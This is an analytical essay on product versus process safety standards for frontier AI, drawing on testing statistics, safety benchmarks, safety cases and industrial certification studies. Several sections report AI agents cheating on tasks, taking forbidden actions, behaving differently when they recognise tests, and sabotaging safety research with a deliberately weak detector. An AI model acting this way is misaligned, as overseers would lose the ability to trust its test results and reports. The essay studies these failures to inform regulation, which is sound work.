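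Incident counts also depend on who reports them. Field workers at one company told Provan, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." A developer that encouraged honest reporting could therefore record more incidents after adopting a good process, even as it became safer. Researchers would need some incident reports from sources the developer doesn't control, such as customers or the owners of systems that a model broke into.

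## Whether a model's safety can be specified and measured

Regulators can use product tests to assess a model before it causes harm, whereas incident reports come afterward. If they could test for every property that matters, they would have little reason to care how a company runs its reviews. How much they can test for depends on the rarity of the failures they want to rule out and on whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

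### How many tests are enough

Suppose the coding-agent company tightens its limit on harmful commands from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

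Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To lower this bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails once, the company needs about 47,000 tests for the same bound.

A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks cleanly, so a company may be tempted to try again. If it could take the test ten times and report only the best result, even an agent exactly at the limit would pass about 40% of the time. A product test therefore needs at least one process rule requiring the company to record every attempt.

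Running 30,000 tasks is affordable for software, but 1 in 10,000 may not be a strict enough limit. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that limit allows 100 harmful commands a day. Limiting the agent to one harmful command every 100 days would require a rate of 1 in 100 million, and testing for that rate would take 300 million tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the company makes its 30,000 tests by rewording 300 tasks, and the agent handles every version of a task alike, the company has only 300 independent results and an upper bound of 1%. The company's tests also omit live databases. If 1% of customers' tasks involve a live database and the agent damages it in 1 of every 50 such tasks, the agent could pass every test with a real failure rate of at least 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit.

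*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that testing alone can't establish very high reliability. If an engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and then watches a program run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *T* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *T*). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 10,000 without failing, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running another billion.

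Littlewood and Strigini also examined evidence from the design, the development process and experience with similar programs, and found it too weak to close such a large gap. Their argument therefore identifies a limit of product standards but does not show that process standards can overcome it. For the most catastrophic failures, it may be safer to limit the damage a system can do than to rely on an extremely low failure rate.

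### What current tests measure

Frontier models still fail often enough for tests of ordinary size to be useful. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeat.

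A model that made random errors on 3% of its answers would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families, since each family has four questions asked four times. The best models did much better, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. A tester therefore learns more from asking new questions than from repeating old ones.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so its scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. It also tests single answers, not agents carrying out tasks. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models improved significantly on it in six months, so a pass mark written into a standard could soon be too easy to meet.

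*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

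The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Even if an agent cheated in none of the 25, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat is about 11%, and repeating the same scenarios doesn't lower it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the items are good tests.

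Cheating rates for the same model vary between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. If a standard allowed cheating in up to 5% of runs, the model would pass on the first test and fail on the second. Both results could be correct, since the tests use different tasks. A standard would have to specify which tasks count, and whether copying a competitor's work is as serious as deleting another team's file.

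Testers also have to detect the cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway. The institute, AISI, used an AI monitor to review each model's reasoning and actions, and warns that its results are lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor caught 80% of cheating and reported a rate of 8%, the true rate would be 10%.

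Measurements of ability can be even less precise. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. If a rule had required extra safeguards for models above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it applied to Opus 4.6.

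### What safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger known risks, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

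A good internal review might find some of those risks, which supports the case for process standards. But the exploratory benchmarks show that testing can also uncover new problems. A product standard could require outside testers to carry out an open-ended search, although they would struggle to agree on a pass mark in advance.

Most of the benchmarks also don't measure how serious a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm. A coding agent that deletes a temporary file and one that deletes a hospital's records could get the same score.

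To connect test results with real use, they propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity. Self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real conversations in their data, and hate or toxicity about 14 in 10,000:

- Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 90,000
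- Hate or toxicity: 0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 1 in 15,000

The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the estimated exposure differs about sixfold. The exposure estimate is more informative than a refusal rate, but it doesn't measure harm, because one answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more harm than thousands of insults.

### When a model recognises a test

A tester's calculations are of little use if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. They want evaluations that still work when a model recognises the test and hides its dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies.

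Suppose the coding agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but issues a harmful command in 1 of every 1,000 other tasks. In 30,000 tests, the tester would see about three failures and estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. If the agent recognised every test, the tester would see no failures. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because the agent fails only in tasks it takes to be real.

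A model can also behave differently in different settings even if it does not recognise that it is being tested. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat in programming exercises. After Anthropic trained it further to correct its behaviour, the model seemed well behaved in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. It would have passed a standard that required only chat tests.

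When the researchers asked the same model for help with code for the study, it tried to sabotage the safety research by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly use AI to run safety evaluations. A product standard may therefore have to cover how the developer checks the AI that does the testing.

### The argument over perplexity

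One alternative is to use a measurement that doesn't depend on how a model chooses to act. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that developers have kept out of its training data. Pachocki reports its logarithm, also called the loss:

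loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76 and a typical probability of about 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a particular safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models' reasoning. Loss would help them estimate how capable a model is, but it wouldn't measure whether the model is safe. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

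Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. This can make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

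IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

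Kaplan also thinks developers could game the limit. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A company could stop pretraining just above the limit and use the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning. The limit might then increase the danger, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. A company could also leave out training data that resembles the test text, which would worsen the model's score without making it much less capable elsewhere.

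Companies also divide text into tokens differently and use different test data, so their scores aren't normally comparable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft got around this by testing a model on OpenAI's private data, with OpenAI's permission, and dividing the text the same way. Regulators could require a common test, but they would have to keep its text out of every company's training data.

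The two sides are closer than this suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that loss misses gains from reasoning and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". IT之家 reports that Kaplan wanted to combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The auditors and the delay are process requirements, so a proposal that began with a single number ended up needing both product and process standards.

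### Looking inside the model

Kaplan's safety figures show why researchers want evidence beyond a model's behaviour. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Kaplan cautioned that models have also become more aware of being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model could score better just by being better at spotting tests.

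Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, might help to show whether the model has hidden harmful tendencies. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating its internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A safety assessment could include their output as supporting evidence, but a product standard couldn't yet require proof that a model has no hidden harmful tendencies.

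### Safety cases

Since no single measurement is enough, a company has to combine several, along with evidence about how it obtained them. A safety case sets out this combination, and engineers often build one from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the agent rarely deletes the wrong files". Evidence is a test result, record or other fact that supports a claim, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is sufficient.

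The coding-agent company might make this main claim: when customers have backups switched on, the agent permanently destroys data in no more than 1 task in a million. The company divides it into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues a destructive command in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tests without a failure | Product |
| The backup system fails to restore at most 1 in 100 deletions | 300 staged deletions, all restored | Product |
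| The tests resemble customers' work | The risk officer's comparison of the tests with customers' plans | Process |
| The company releases the version it tested | Version records and a log of every test attempt | Process |
| The company will notice if any of this changes | Monitoring after release and practice drills | Both |

The argument is that data is lost permanently only if the agent issues a destructive command and the backup fails. The limits are 1 in 10,000 for destructive commands and 1 in 100 for backup failures, which multiply to 1 in a million. Testing that combined limit directly would take about 3 million tasks, but the company has used 30,300. It has 95% confidence in each limit, so it can be at least 90% confident that both hold, provided that the tests are representative.

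A reviewer can now look for the weakest step. The multiplication is valid only if the backup restores the agent's real deletions as reliably as the staged ones. If the agent tends to delete the backups along with the data, the second limit gives no protection, and permanent losses could occur in as many as 1 in 10,000 tasks, 100 times the claimed rate. The reviewer might also find that the risk officer's comparison leaves out live databases. A reviewer who had only a signature to inspect could not see either problem.

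Pachocki wants developers to work together to find flaws in safety cases for new models. This would help address an objection that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion and overlook evidence against it, and she recommended that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

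A safety case can also become the kind of paperwork it was meant to replace. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated preparing it largely as a box-ticking exercise. The case missed serious fire hazards that a careful study should have found.

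Another difficulty for AI is that a safety case may contain precise numbers for some claims and little more than judgement for others. The company can calculate how many clean tests it needs, but nobody can calculate the probability that the risk officer has thought of every important use. Readers may not see this difference if they look only at the final figure of 1 in a million. A case also goes out of date whenever the company changes the model. Rewriting the whole case each time may be too much work to do carefully, but a company that updates only the parts it thinks have changed may miss an effect somewhere else.

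Defenders of safety cases can answer that these weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A company that releases the agent after a clean test already assumes that the test resembles customers' work, and a safety case requires the company to state that assumption and offer evidence for it. But a written assumption helps only if the reviewer knows enough to challenge it and has the power to delay the release.

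## Whether process standards changed organisations in other industries

A safety case relies partly on evidence about how a company works, so it matters whether process standards make companies work more safely. Factories and chemical plants have followed such standards for decades, and researchers have compared adopters with non-adopters on injuries, accidents and pollution. Their findings vary a lot, partly because companies usually choose whether to adopt a standard, and those that do may already have been different.

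### How selection misleads

Suppose a group of factories adopts a safety standard, and their injury rate falls from 5.0 to 3.6 per 100 workers a year. A consultant who sells certification might compare the new rate with the average of 6.0 for all uncertified factories and claim that certification cuts injuries by 40%.

But the certified factories already had a rate of 5.0 before they adopted the standard, perhaps because they had newer machines or managers who cared more about safety. This pre-existing difference between adopters and non-adopters is a selection effect.

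| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Similar uncertified factories | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All uncertified factories | | 6.0 |

A fairer comparison uses uncertified factories that also started at 5.0 and resemble the certified ones in size and industry. If their rate fell to 4.5 over the same years, the certified factories would probably have reached about 4.5 without the standard. The standard would then account for the drop from 4.5 to 3.6, which is 20%.

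Many of the better studies use some form of difference-in-differences, matching adopters with similar non-adopters and comparing how much each group changed. But if a factory hires a new manager who both applies for the certificate and replaces the dangerous machines, the estimated effect of the standard will include the effect of the new machines. Factories also spend months or years preparing for certification, so a researcher who starts counting on the date of the certificate will miss any fall in injuries during the preparation.

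### Injuries at work

OHSAS 18001, first published in 1999, was the main international management-system standard for health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required procedures and set no limit on harm.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. After matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, they estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

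A customer choosing a supplier can use both findings, because a certified workplace is likely to be safer whatever the reason. A government considering making the standard compulsory can expect only the 20%, and perhaps less, because companies forced to adopt it might be less committed than those that volunteered.

A Danish study found that OHSAS 18001 certification had almost no effect on workplace accidents. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 adopters with 12,297 matched workplaces between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower than the matched workplaces'. Three years after certification, the gap was 15%. The study also found no decrease in reportable accidents overall.

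Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell whether the Danish adopters had always been safer or had improved while preparing for the audit. The standard would explain some of the gap only if they had improved during that preparation.

In Canada, the Certificate of Recognition programme certifies employers' safety management systems. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones from 2000 to 2015. Relative to the change at uncertified firms, the rate of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job, fell by 14% at certified firms, but the rate of disabling injuries fell by only 3%. In Alberta, disabling injuries include both lost-time injuries and those after which a worker stays on with lighter duties, so part of the 14% may come from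 firms giving injured workers lighter duties instead of time off. The American result doesn't fit this explanation well, because restricted-duty cases fell there too.

The effect in Alberta was strongest in transport, manufacturing and trade, and in more recent years. It was also stronger under the standard programme than under a version adapted for small employers.

A much smaller study found no reliable effect. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) followed six manufacturers from 1999 to 2009, three of which gained certificates. With so few companies, it could easily have missed a 20% reduction. At one certified company, the average injury rate fell from 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards, but its yearly rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 9.4 in 2002, the year it obtained the certificate.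 Rates at the other two certified companies barely changed. Ghahramani and Summala suspect that departments left some injuries unreported, perhaps deliberately, especially after certification.

Selection can also make a standard look worse than it is. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2018) analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, 1,898 of them certified. Certified firms had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but neither difference was statistically significant. Their rate of fatal accidents was about 13 times that of uncertified firms, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05. The standard almost certainly did not cause these deaths. Certification was more common in dangerous industries, and the survey covered only one point in time, so it couldn't show whether the firms had become safer.

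Averages also hide large differences between certified organisations. In Denmark, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* found a small group of certified workplaces that made considerably less effort on safety than uncertified ones. Another small group had many systematic procedures but took few specific preventive measures, which could be a sign of window dressing.

### Environmental and quality management

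ISO 14001, the environmental standard, doesn't cap emissions. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash asked whether certified facilities obeyed US clean air law more consistently than others. Of the 3,709 facilities in their sample, 151 were certified by the end of 2001.

The certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time in 2000 and 2001, and the rest 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. After adjusting for which facilities tend to become certified, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

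The adjustment makes the effect much larger because facilities with patchy compliance records and more frequent inspections were more likely to join. Without the standard, the certified group would presumably have done worse than average. The result therefore depends heavily on a statistical model of which facilities join. The model assumes that a facility's past emissions affect its later compliance only through the decision to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption on the grounds that US clean air rules mostly cover equipment and reporting rather than the quantity of emissions. Even if the assumption holds, the standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 percentage points.

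The researchers think the standard addresses two causes of lawbreaking. Managers who don't know the rules have to learn them to set up the system, and managers who knowingly ignore them have to face an outside auditor. The managers and regulators they interviewed often credited the audits, but the study didn't directly test the audits' effect.

In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied pollution itself at more than 3,000 facilities. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, after similar adjustments for past behaviour and the decision to join.

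Later work suggests that the benefit is uneven. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied US makers of transport equipment and concluded that the standard could be useful mainly for large firms. An earlier version, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, found that the standard reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of sites that released the most. It didn't reduce off-site releases, so a site could look cleaner while the waste it sent elsewhere did as much damage as before.

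ISO 9001 is a quality-management standard, so studies of its adopters can show whether orderly procedures make a workplace safer even when safety isn't their purpose. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared adopters with a matched group in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report that injury rates declined slightly among adopters, which they take as support for the view that formal routines help managers notice and remove hazards.

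Some certified organisations gain little because they don't really follow the standard. Olivier Boiral (2012), who interviewed people involved in ISO certification, compared the certificates to academic degrees that students obtain by cramming. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities' environmental performance depended on how well they had implemented ISO 14001. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, the poor implementers had decoupled the certificate from the work. Studies that compare certified with uncertified sites average over good and poor implementers, so a 20% effect could mean that every certified site improved by 20%, or that half improved by 40% and the rest did not improve.

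A certificate can be useful even if it doesn't change the certified organisation's behaviour. In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, Foster and Gutierrez (2016) found that plants with lower compliance costs were more likely to certify under Mexico's Clean Industry programme. The authorities seemed to use certification to identify plants that needed less attention, and inspected more efficiently as a result.

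Suppose half of all plants are certified, and 5% of certified plants and 20% of uncertified plants break the rules. An inspector who visits 100 plants at random will find about 12 or 13 offenders, but one who visits 100 uncertified plants will find about 20. This advantage would shrink if offenders learned that certified plants were inspected less and got certified to avoid inspection.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

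In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) was the first large test of whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, worked. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which King and Lenox say a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress. A member of the trade association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had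 never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, comparing each with others of its size and industry. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity because the chemicals on the official register range from food colouring to phosgene, which has been used as a chemical weapon. Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and improved more slowly afterwards. In a stricter test that relied on companies joining or leaving, the difference in improvement was no longer significant. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it didn't help.

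The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison might have made the programme look successful. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have affected companies outside it rather than its members, by drawing attention to non-members and putting them under pressure to improve.

#### Pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and dealt with selection more directly. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants, which could make the company more likely to join without affecting pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to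 join, which would enrol its Louisiana plant without directly changing that plant's emissions.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the earlier version, most tests showed no average effect on pollution per employee, a few showed a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution, and none showed an average reduction.

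King and Lenox offer one explanation for why joining would make a company dirtier. Membership works like insurance, because a company that causes damage can say it followed the industry's accepted practice. If membership also keeps campaigners and regulators away, the company has less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

The programme may still have done what its founders wanted. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its own institution. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing how the public sees a problem without solving it.

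The programme appears to have worked best at reducing accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They found that members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. But after adjusting for who joined, they estimated that members would have had about 4.3 without the programme and 1.3 with it, a reduction of 69%.

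That is a big correction to the raw numbers, and the result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser threshold than the usual 5%. Matching similar plants gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The effect on fatal accidents alone was not significant.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why accidents fell but pollution didn't. A plant that avoids an explosion saves on liability and insurance, and attention from senior managers is often enough to prevent one. The programme encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting toxic emissions usually requires expensive equipment, and the law left many of the chemicals unrestricted, so companies gained little by cutting them.

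#### After outside certification became compulsory

Critics of Responsible Care often blamed the lack of outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group telephoned 192 participating facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about one in ten answered all nine. In 1996 the trade association introduced peer reviews, which didn't identify breaches of the law, and it made outside certification compulsory from 2005.

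Third-party certification had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents in two studies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities.

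Certification may still have helped despite these results, because severe accidents are rare and a study can miss a real change. The association approved the requirement in 2002, so some companies may have improved before 2005 because they expected to be audited. In the 2014 version, Li and colleagues also found that membership no longer reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up and the easy improvements had already been made.

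Still, the results suggest that outside certification cannot make up for a weak standard. An auditor who finds all the required procedures in place has no grounds to fail a plant, even if it pollutes as much as before.

### Legal duties to plan

American environmental law had long required companies to install particular control equipment or limited how much they could emit. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that it mostly did not regulate how companies ran their plants. In the 1990s, 14 states began to require plants that handled toxic chemicals to review their production processes and write goals and procedures for reducing the risks. The Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer described is of this type.

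*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in these states with those elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants under planning laws had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by replacing a solvent, rather than treat the waste afterwards.

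A law that requires firms to write plans could reduce pollution even if nobody has to follow them. Once the law has made a firm pay for planning, the firm will usually act on any saving it finds, as Coglianese and Lazer's arithmetic implies. On this account, planning laws work best where reducing harm also saves money, as when a plant wastes less of a costly chemical.

Selection is less of a problem here because individual plants couldn't choose whether the law applied to them. But states chose whether to pass the laws, and those that did may also have had stricter inspectors or more active environmental groups. Total weight is a cruder measure than the toxicity-weighted figures in the Responsible Care studies. A plant could replace 100 pounds of a mild chemical with 50 pounds of a much more toxic one and appear to have improved.

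*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and in how they designed them, to study the programmes' effects. It found strong evidence that such programmes can affect toxic releases. It also found that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect.

### Where process standards worked

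No single feature separates the successes from the failures, but some of the usual explanations fit better than others.

| Programme and harm | Who checked | Cost of the harm to the firm itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, injuries at work | Certifier | High | 20% fewer cases in the US; no further fall after certification in Denmark |
| ISO 14001, breaches of clean air law | Certifier | High, through penalties | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |
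| Responsible Care to 2001, severe accidents | The firm | High | 69% fewer, but very uncertain |
| Responsible Care to 2001, toxic emissions | Mostly the firm | Often low | No reduction, and possibly an increase |
| Responsible Care from 2005, accidents and emissions | Certifier | High for accidents, often low for emissions | No detectable change from certification |
| State planning laws, toxic releases | State regulator | Often low | Larger reductions |

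Firms' financial interest in safety seems to explain these results better than outside checks do. Severe accidents seem to have fallen without an outside auditor, and adding one later had no visible effect. Injuries, explosions and fines all cost firms money, so managers had a reason to use the procedures once they had them. The state planning laws are the main exception, although some of the changes they prompted probably saved money too.

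Government pressure is another recurring factor. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Potoski and Prakash likewise do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law behind it were weaker.

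Perhaps the best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful and called the federal regulator its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Electricity companies also competed less with one another than chemical companies did, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business.

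The evidence about which firms benefit is less consistent. ISO 14001 seems to have helped facilities with imperfect records slightly more than those with perfect ones, and it reduced releases mainly at the sites that polluted most, which had the most room to improve. But in Short and Toffel's study, the worst compliers were the least likely to keep their promises. To benefit, a firm may need both a problem and some willingness to fix it, and a process standard mostly helps it find the problem.

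### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers share some of the features of organisations where process standards succeeded. They are large and can afford specialist staff, and an incident at one can damage the reputation of the rest, as Bhopal damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. That gives them a reason to set up shared rules, though Responsible Care shows that the same motive can produce a programme that mainly protects the industry's image.

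A developer's losses from a failure depend on who is harmed. If a coding agent wipes a customer's database, the customer may leave or sue, so the developer has reasons to prevent it, much as a factory has reasons to prevent injuries. If the agent breaks into a stranger's computers, or a model helps someone build a weapon, most of the damage falls on people outside the firm. Those harms are more like toxic emissions, for which the evidence for voluntary standards is weakest. Liability or fines could make the developer pay for some of the damage. Evidence on laws that require firms to plan is therefore probably a better guide to laws such as California's SB 53 than evidence on voluntary certification, except that SB 53 also requires companies to follow their plans.

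The worst harms from AI may also be rare and severe, but most of these studies counted common ones. A fall in minor injuries can even be misleading. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel chaired by James Baker found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. An AI company could make the same mistake if its agents wrongly deleted fewer files each month but nobody checked whether they could escape a test environment.

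Rare harms are also hard to study. Suppose six developers each have one serious incident a year on average, three of them adopt a standard, and it prevents 20% of their incidents. A researcher would need nearly 120 years of data, with about 350 incidents at the three developers without the standard, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the standard prevented 80% of incidents, roughly six years would be enough.

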